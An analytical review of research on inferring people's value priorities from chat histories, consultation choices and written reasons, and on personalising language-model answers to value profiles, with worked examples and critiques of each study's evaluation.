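A questionnaire asks everyone about tradition, but most people write for weeks without mentioning it. Some take it for granted, some have had no occasion to bring it up, and some don't care about it. Van der Meer and colleagues count mentions, so all three groups get a low share for tradition, as though they had ranked it last.

*Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, September 2026) addresses this problem directly. Its system builds value profiles from people's chat histories. It splits each history into conversations wherever there is a two-hour gap, and a language model rates from 1 to 5 how strongly the person demonstrates each of Schwartz's ten values in each conversation. A 1 requires evidence that the person rejects the value or acts against it. If there is no evidence either way, the model must answer "no data", and the conversation doesn't count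 towards that value. In the prompt's example, someone who mocks traditional customs gets a 1 for tradition, and someone who never mentions them gets "no data".

The team added this option after a pilot in which models without it gave low ratings to values that had not come up. They don't report how large the effect was, but it could be large. In their study, the model found evidence about tradition in only 18% of conversations. Suppose a person scores 4 for tradition in 18 conversations out of 100 and doesn't mention it in the other 82. If the model marks those 82 "no data", the average is 4. If it gives them a 1, the average is 1.54, which makes a person who values tradition appear to oppose it.

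Conversations that do contain evidence aren't equally informative, so Koo and colleagues give each rating a weight:

weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × insight / 100) × confidence / 100

The language model rates each conversation from 0 to 100 on insight, which is how much it reveals about the person's values in general, and on confidence, which is how much evidence it contains for the value in question. At equal confidence, the most revealing conversation counts five times as much as the least revealing one. The model produces both ratings, so a joke that it misclassifies as serious can get a high weight. One participant rejected a low rating for universalism because it came from a joke with his mother.

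The model also rated some values much more often than others, and it rated self-direction, stimulation and conformity in over 94% of conversations. It seems unlikely that nearly every chat contains real evidence about conformity, so a "no data" option probably reduces the problem without removing it.

### The same person in different company

*Value Faces* produces a separate profile for each relationship. Eighteen people, mostly students, contributed 79 chat logs with friends, relatives, colleagues and groups. To test whether the profiles differ, the team set some conversations aside and had a program guess from the value ratings alone which relationship each came from. It was right 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% for random guessing. The values people express therefore depend on whom they are talking to, though the profiles of different relationships overlap a good deal.

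Participants partly recognised the differences the system had found. Before seeing their profiles, they judged statements such as "I show more achievement towards this person than towards that one." Their non-neutral answers agreed with the system on the direction of the difference 71% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. The team asked only about the largest differences, so the figure would probably be lower for smaller ones.

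Many of the differences have an ordinary explanation. One participant had uploaded chats from two group projects, and he scored higher on power and lower on benevolence in the one he led than in the other. He put this down to what each role required. Another scored high on achievement in a group devoted to finishing video games as fast as possible, where the chat was mostly about that goal. A third said he valued achievement far more than his chats showed.

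Koo and colleagues therefore call these profiles *demonstrated values* and do not treat any of them as the person's real profile. A researcher who had only the chats from the first project could easily have concluded that its leader cares about power.

### How much text, from how many settings

Researchers have set different minimums for the amount of text. Boyd and colleagues required 200 words from each Facebook user, and Koo and colleagues required two months of messages and ten conversations per relationship. In van der Meer and colleagues' study, all six positive results came from profiles with at least ten value mentions. None of these teams showed that its minimum is enough for a claim about one person.

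The number of conversations needed depends partly on how much a person's ratings vary. If they typically differ from the person's average by one point on the five-point scale, ten rated conversations give a margin of error of about 0.6 points, and 40 give about 0.3. A value that seldom comes up requires many more conversations. Tradition appears in 18% of them, so getting ten ratings for it takes about 56 conversations.

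More text from the same setting reduces only part of the error. Suppose a person's average for a value also differs between relationships, typically by half a point. For n conversations spread evenly over k relationships, the typical error in estimating the person's overall average is

√(0.5² / k + 1² / n)

For 100 conversations with one friend, this is 0.51 points. Having 1,000 conversations with the same friend reduces it only to 0.50, but spreading 100 conversations over four relationships reduces it to 0.27. These figures are invented, but whenever people vary much between settings, adding a few settings helps more than adding a lot of text.

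The formula also assumes that the settings are a fair sample of the person's life, and chats often aren't. Some people who tried *Value Faces* held back conversations they considered too sensitive, and one participant texted his friends but phoned his father about anything important. A claim about what somebody values in general therefore needs texts from several roles and relationships, and preferably the person's own view of the result. It also helps to leave out one setting at a time and check whether the profile stays roughly the same.

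A more limited claim needs less evidence. The Dutch citizen who wrote about loneliness may have explained several choices in the consultation, but all of them concerned the lockdown and were made in a single week. Together, the explanations could show what the citizen cared about in that decision, which is what the government wanted to know, but they would be poor evidence of what the same person values at work or at home.

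## Working out which value a writer puts first

People's explanations of a decision can show what mattered to them, but often don't show which value they would give up for another. The citizen who wrote about loneliness seems to expect visits to save lives, and so may see no conflict between safety and mental health. Only a conflict between the two would show which one the citizen puts first, for example if the citizen expected visits to cause deaths and still wanted them.

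Texts that involve a trade-off between values can get the same labels even when their writers rank those values differently. Suppose three people comment on a mask rule. The first writes, "Masks keep people safe, but nobody should force me to wear one." The second writes, "I hate being told what to wear, but I'll do it until the wards are empty." The third writes, "We have to think of both safety and freedom." An annotator who records only which values are present will label all three comments "safety" and "freedom". But the first writer puts freedom before safety, the second puts safety before freedom, and the third doesn't say which comes first. Counting how often each value is mentioned doesn't help much either, because people often write at length about the value they are prepared to give up.

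Even when writers have a clear order in mind, readers may be unable to recover it. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, had people rank the values relevant to a question and then write an answer guided by that ranking. A language model then compared each answer with its writer's ranking. It found that 95.3% of the answers fitted the chosen values, but it could confirm their order in only 34.9%. Even that figure may be too high, because when the team swapped each writer's top two values, the model still confirmed the false order in 12.5% of cases.

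### Whether priorities hold across situations

A person's priorities are harder to estimate if they change from one setting to another. Schwartz's theory assumes that they don't, so his standard questionnaire mentions no particular setting. *Revisiting the Trans-situationality of Values in Schwartz’s Portrait Values Questionnaire* (De Wet et al., 2019) tested this assumption with 52 sociology students in Austria and 61 in South Africa. The students completed the general questionnaire, then a version with their family and home in mind, and two weeks later a version with university in mind. The team concluded that people have one universal set of values but rank them somewhat differently depending on the setting they are thinking about.

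The samples are small, and the timing makes it hard to judge the size of the effect. The students completed the general and home versions one after the other, so they may have repeated answers they remembered, which would make priorities look stable. They completed the university version two weeks later, so ordinary fluctuations in their answers would make priorities look unstable.

The students also rated how important each value is in a setting, which is different from deciding which value to put first when two conflict. The person in Liscio's example, who prefers freedom to safety except in a pandemic, may give each value the same weight throughout and choose differently because the stakes differ. Suppose a unit of freedom is worth 3 points to them and a unit of safety 2. In a pandemic, a mask rule takes away one unit of freedom and brings four units of safety, so they lose 3 points, gain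 8 and accept the rule. In an ordinary winter, the same rule might bring only one unit of safety, so they would lose 3 points, gain 2 and reject it.

Researchers seldom know what a person believes is at stake, so they can't easily tell whether a change in that person's position reflects new priorities or new beliefs about the stakes. During an epidemic, for example, someone who thinks that loneliness kills more people than the virus may support visits and still have the same priorities as a neighbour who opposes them.

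### Estimating a ranking from choices and reasons

One way to avoid this problem is to estimate priorities for a single decision. Liscio does this with data from the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân, a participatory value evaluation like the one on Covid. Participants divided 100 points among six policy options and could explain each allocation in writing, and 876 people wrote 3,229 explanations. Four annotators drew up a list of 18 values from these, and the study used the five most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

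The method starts with a table that marks each value as relevant (1) or not relevant (0) to each option. A value is relevant to an option if the annotators found it in at least 20 explanations of that option, whoever wrote them. Here are the published counts and resulting marks for three options and three values.

| Value | The market decides | Residents do it themselves | A few large energy sites |
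|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 102 → 1 | 85 → 1 | 85 → 1 |
| Nature and landscape | 11 → 0 | 29 → 1 | 269 → 1 |
| Self-determination | 7 → 0 | 305 → 1 | 8 → 0 |

Suppose a citizen gives 30 points to the market, 50 to the residents and 20 to the large sites. She explains only the 50 points: "We want to decide for ourselves what goes on our roofs." The annotators label her explanation as self-determination.

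1. **Rank the values by her choices.** Each value gets the points of every option it is relevant to. Cost-effectiveness gets 30 + 50 + 20 = 100, nature and landscape 50 + 20 = 70, and self-determination 50.
2. **Compare this ranking with her reasons.** She explained the residents option by self-determination, yet that value ranks below two that she never mentioned. The method trusts the reason and assumes that the table is wrong about her. In her copy of the table, it changes the entries for cost-effectiveness and for nature and landscape under the residents option from 1 to 0.
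3. **Add up the points again.** Cost-effectiveness now has 30 + 20 = 50, nature and landscape 20, and self-determination still 50.
4. **Break ties with her reasons.** She mentioned self-determination and not cost-effectiveness, so self-determination comes first.

Her final order is self-determination, then cost-effectiveness, then nature and landscape. Self-determination had ranked last based on her choices alone, and would have ranked first based on her reasons alone, with the other two values tied.

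Another correction applies to people who give different reasons for different options. Suppose the table links both leadership and self-determination to two options, and someone explains one option by leadership and the other by self-determination. The method then removes from each option the value that the person didn't mention for it. The combined procedure makes this correction before the others, but the correction has no effect on people who gave only one reason.

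In Liscio's description of step 2, the correction applies only to values that the person never mentions, but his pseudocode also removes values that the person mentions elsewhere. Both versions give the same result for the example.

Much of the conflict in the example comes from the table. Self-determination appears in 305 explanations of the residents option, and nature and landscape in only 29, but the table counts both as 1. If the points were instead divided among the five values in proportion to these counts, the citizen's choices would give about 27 points each to self-determination and cost-effectiveness and 18 to nature and landscape, and would hardly conflict with her reason. Liscio also suggests looking for alternatives to a table of ones and zeros.

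In the table, cost-effectiveness is relevant to all six options, so it gets all 100 points from every participant. A ranking based only on choices therefore puts it first or joint first for everyone, whatever they chose.

### How well the estimates matched two readers

To evaluate the methods, two evaluators who knew the consultation and had experience with values read participants' choices and explanations. They judged which of two values a participant preferred, or whether the two were equal. They made 1,047 comparisons and answered "I do not know" in 281 (27%). Both gave a judgement on 269 comparisons and agreed on 122 (45%, kappa = 0.247). The table shows how often each method gave the answer that both evaluators chose.

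| Basis of the ranking | Match with both evaluators |
|---|---|
| Choices alone | 27.0% |
| Choices, corrected when reasons for different options conflict | 22.1% |
| Choices, with reasons breaking ties | 44.3% |
| Choices, corrected when reasons conflict with the ranking | 59.8% |
| Reasons alone | 68.9% |
| Choices with all three corrections | 71.3% |

Liscio concludes that adding reasons makes the estimates much more like human ones than using choices alone, and the figures support this. But the combined method did hardly better than counting the values in people's reasons, with 87 matches in 122 comparisons (71.3%) against 84 (68.9%). Liscio says that more data would have to confirm this advantage.

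The 27% for choices alone is below the 33% expected from picking one of the three answers at random, but choices may still be informative. The evaluators saw only pairs of values on which the methods disagreed, so the percentages don't show how well the methods would do on ordinary pairs. The choice-based ranking also had to put cost-effectiveness first for everybody.

A larger problem is that nobody asked the participants how they ranked the values. The evaluators saw how each participant had spread 100 points over a few broad options, alongside a written reason such as "We want to decide for ourselves." They would tend to rely on the reason, so the test favours methods that also rely on the reasons. The evaluators' low agreement also suggests that choices and reasons together are often not enough to determine the ranking.

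### Whether reasons should outrank choices

Liscio gives people's stated reasons priority over their actions, based on a philosophical account in which a person who values something is willing to let it inform their decisions about what to do. Someone who values online privacy, for example, will treat it as a reason when deciding what to post. If she says privacy is important but then shares a photo of her colleagues, the method gives more weight to her statement, because the statement is more likely than the action to come from deliberation.

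The example could just as well support the opposite conclusion. Perhaps she likes to think of herself as a private person but doesn't care enough about privacy to leave the photo out. A writer can mention a value without giving anything up for it. In the energy consultation, people divided the points first and then wrote their reasons for the municipality to read. Someone who chose the cheapest option might well have found it more respectable to write about nature.

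People may also take their reasons from the wording of the options. Of the 458 mentions of leadership in the consultation, 349 were in explanations of one option, in which "the municipality takes the lead". Some of these people surely wanted somebody to take charge, but others may only have repeated the phrase. Counting reasons put leadership first on average, while the choice-based ranking put it last. If the municipality had worded that option differently, leadership might have dropped several places even if people's values were the same.

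On the other hand, people can choose only among the options on offer, and within their means. A resident who cares most about the landscape can't show it if every option spoils the view. A tenant may give no points to private solar panels because she has no roof of her own. In the Covid consultation, the choices alone would not have shown the concern for mental health that people expressed in their explanations.

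People can also make the same choice for different reasons. Yao and colleagues describe two people who both want to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The one from Singapore stresses that information should be accurate and verifiable, while the one from China stresses public safety and social order.

Some choices have little to do with values. Yao and colleagues examined conversations about values or controversial subjects, taken from an existing collection in which people chose between chatbot answers and explained their preferences. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7% mentioned how helpful the answer was. The share that mentioned values did not rise steadily as the two answers differed more in the values they expressed. A program that inferred values from these choices would often be learning what people find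 useful.

A fixed rule that ranks reasons above choices, or choices above reasons, is therefore hard to defend. A choice is better evidence when the person had real alternatives and gave something up for it. Reasons are better evidence when the writer admits a drawback, as in "It will be more expensive, but at least we decide ourselves." Here the writer mentions both values and puts making their own decisions above saving money. If the choice and the reason are both weak evidence, the researcher should leave the order open or ask the writer.

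### Using conflicts to decide whom to ask

Liscio's follow-up study uses these conflicts to decide which participants in a consultation to go back to when it isn't possible to ask everyone. The method selects those whose choices differ most from their stated reasons and asks them whether a language model has correctly labelled the values in their explanations. The model is then trained on their answers and used to label the remaining explanations. If the labels were right and the conflict is real, the system could invite the person to reconsider a choice or add a reason.

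For this strategy, Liscio measures how far two rankings differ with the Kemeny distance, which adds 2 for every pair of values in opposite orders and 1 for every pair tied in only one ranking. Going by her choices, the citizen in the example ranked cost first, nature second and self-determination third, but going by her reasons, she ranked self-determination first and the other two equal. Two pairs are reversed and one is tied in only one ranking, so the distance is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, out of a maximum of 6 for three values.

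Liscio tested the strategy in a simulation, using the annotators' existing labels in place of participants' replies. Liscio first trained a Dutch language model on the explanations of 10% of the participants, then used the strategy to add the explanations of another 39 people in each of five rounds. For comparison, Liscio also tried selecting people at random and selecting the explanations whose labels the model predicted with the least confidence.

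The strategy had no clear advantage over either alternative. All three came close to the best F1 score, 0.64, once the model had trained on about 30% of the explanations, and the estimated rankings improved at a similar pace. Selecting uncertain explanations produced slightly worse rankings at one early stage, but Liscio considers the difference too small to draw a conclusion.

The distance measure may be part of the cause. Someone who mentions none of the five values has a reason-based ranking made up only of ties. If their choice-based ranking has no ties, each of the ten pairs adds 1, and the distance is 10. The average distance in the consultation was 8.0, so a person who said nothing about values can look more contradictory than the average participant. Liscio found that the strategy tended to select people who had written few explanations. The "no data" rule in *Value Faces* prevents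 the similar mistake of counting silence as opposition. Here, counting only the pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order would give the silent participant a distance of 0, but Liscio did not test this.

The same study shows roughly how much labelling errors affect a ranking. Rankings based on the model's labels differed from those based on human labels by an average distance of 1.88 out of a possible 20, which is less than reversing one pair would produce. However, the model had trained on the same explanations it was labelling, so the error would probably be larger on new ones.

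This experiment had no participants, so it can't show whether such questions make people reconsider. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024), the paper version of both studies, describes the strategy as a way to address inconsistencies between people's choices and their motivations. But confirming a label only establishes whether a value is present. To learn which value someone puts first, it would be better to ask about a case in which the values conflict. The energy planner could ask, "Would you still want residents to decide if it cost everyone more?" For the nursing homes, the question could be, "Would you still allow visits if they caused more deaths than they prevented?"

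### From a questionnaire to a particular case

A researcher who can't ask a person about their priorities in a new situation might try to predict them from the person's general values. Yao and colleagues' dataset, Re³Culture, allows a direct test because it records both for the same people. More than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore completed a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. Each then chose a topic, such as family or work, and wrote three to five principles about how people should behave, ranked by importance.

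Next, they chose a concrete question on that topic. It had to score at least 4 on importance in their culture, how differently other cultures would answer it, and how likely it was to arise in real life. They then selected and ranked the relevant values, wrote an answer, and listed responses they would consider inappropriate. They did all this once from their own point of view and once from what they took to be their community's, to keep the two separate in the dataset.

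To test the questionnaire, the team used a language model to translate the values that people had ranked for each question into Schwartz's ten. They then took pairs of values where a person had ranked one above the other for a question, and checked whether that person's questionnaire put them in the same order. It did so in about 53% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Questionnaires from people with very different general values predicted the person's rankings less well, so a person's own profile contains some information about their decisions, but very little.

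The 53% figure may understate the connection. A 21-item questionnaire has only about two items for each of Schwartz's ten values, so its rankings are noisy, and translation by a language model adds more noise. The team also looked for questions that allow several reasonable orders of priority, and general values might predict decisions better where less is in dispute. Differences in stakes would also lower the figure, because a person who cares more about freedom than safety, and says so in the questionnaire, will still put safety first when little freedom is at risk.

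The weights varied by topic. In questions about law, rights and social justice, conformity carried more weight on average than self-direction (0.201 against 0.153). In questions about personal life choices, self-direction carried about three times as much weight as conformity (0.361 against 0.115). Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that one profile can't fit every context. But some of the difference may reflect which values were relevant to the question more than which ones participants put first. Participants selected values from a list made for each question, and conformity is likely to come up more often when the question is about obeying the law.

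People from the same culture answering questions on the same topic had the most similar rankings. This suggests starting from a person's decisions on a similar subject when estimating their priorities in a new case. The Dutch citizen's explanations of other lockdown choices would probably predict their view on nursing homes better than a general questionnaire.

### Answers that match a value profile

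Language models can also use a value profile to give advice, but doing this well does not show that they can predict what a person would decide. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) pairs 152 very different profiles, taken from a survey of 959 Americans, with dilemmas written by a language model. In each dilemma, two of Schwartz's values conflict. In one, the organiser of a town festival has to decide whether to allow a spectacular water-sports show next to a protected seagrass bed.

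For each dilemma, a language model rates every value's relevance r as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies this by u, the value's importance to the user compared with the user's own average:

score = u × r

The prompt lists the two values with the highest scores as ones to favour, and relevant values that matter less to the user than average as ones to play down. In the strongest version, the researchers also trained small additions to the model, one for each value. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the user's profile.

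| Information given to the model | Correlation with the profile |
|---|---|
| None | 0.131 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 |
| The full value profile | 0.292 |
| Selected values only | 0.372 |
| Selected values, plus training | 0.522 |

These results are for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model by current standards. Demographic information was almost useless, and a few relevant values worked better than the full profile. Personalisation lowered the average score for logical quality from 4.0 out of 5 with no information to 3.8 with selected values, and to 3.4 when the researchers added training. The models were also worse at expressing values such as power and achievement than care for others.

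Poole and Jahanbakhsh state that they are not trying to predict users' choices, and their measure could penalise a correct prediction. Suppose someone generally puts freedom before safety but would put safety first in a pandemic. An answer that correctly predicts this choice would lower the correlation. Yao and colleagues' 53% suggests that such reversals are common.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh checked the machine's ratings of values against people's. In one study, 51 participants rated how strongly answers expressed particular values, and their ratings correlated at 0.48 with the machine's. They rated the selected values only slightly higher in the personalised answers (4.62 out of 6) than in the ordinary ones (4.44). The study covered only the version that works by prompting, so it doesn't show how people would rate the answers with the highest correlation.

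In the other study, 52 participants rated the logic of the answers. The automatic judge agreed with a person at a kappa of 0.21, while two people agreed with each other at 0.10. Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that the judge tracks human judgement. On average, it ranked the versions in the same order as people did, but 0.21 is weak agreement on individual answers, and doing better than a second person is a low standard when people agree so little.

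### Predicting this person's choice

A test of prediction has to compare the model's answer with what a particular person decided. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues come close to this in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, which uses the World Values Survey, a large international questionnaire. They give a language model some of a person's statements and ask it to predict that person's judgements on other matters. They report critical limitations in how well models do this. The task is easier to interpret than most because each prediction can be checked against the person's real answer. But a person can judge a survey statement without giving up one value for another.

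As with labelling, accuracy on such a test means little unless it is compared with a simple baseline. If 70% of citizens want to open the nursing homes, a program that predicts this for everyone is right 70% of the time, so a language model that reaches 74% is only 4 points better than the baseline.

Even those 4 points may reflect what Dutch citizens tend to think rather than anything specific to the person. To find out, the researcher can give the model the explanations of a different, randomly chosen citizen and have it predict the same decisions. If it still gets 73% right, only one point depends on the individual. A model that fails this test may still write a convincing answer for each citizen, but the answer could just as well have come from another citizen. Yao and colleagues' comparison with other people's questionnaires is a similar test.

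A model can also misread a person's values when her choices have more than one explanation. Suppose a resident has always chosen the option that gives residents a say, and that option has always been the cheapest. Her choices could equally reflect a concern for self-determination or a preference for low prices. A choice in which the option with a say costs more would distinguish the two. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built the Deep Value Benchmark around this problem. Its examples of choices deliberately pair deeper values with superficial features, to test which of the two a model learns.

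Asking a simulated citizen about its values is no substitute for such tests. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compares language models' stated values with the actions they choose in cultural and social scenarios. Agreement was highest for GPT-4o-mini, at 0.653, and mostly below 0.25 for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. These are old models, and the study concerns their own stated values, not their portrayal of particular people. The results are still a reason for caution, because a model that correctly states that a citizen puts safety first may not choose accordingly when it answers for that citizen.

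The Covid consultation would allow a better test. A researcher could hide each participant's decision on the nursing homes and have a model predict it from the same person's other choices and explanations. The researcher would compare this prediction with the majority's decision, a prediction from the choices alone, and a prediction from somebody else's explanations. If the model was more accurate than all three, the explanations would contain something about the individual that the choices don't. That might still not be a value priority, since the model could have learned that people who mention a grandmother tend to want the homes open. To show that it had learned the priority, the model would also have to predict which of these people change their minds when told that the visits would cause deaths.
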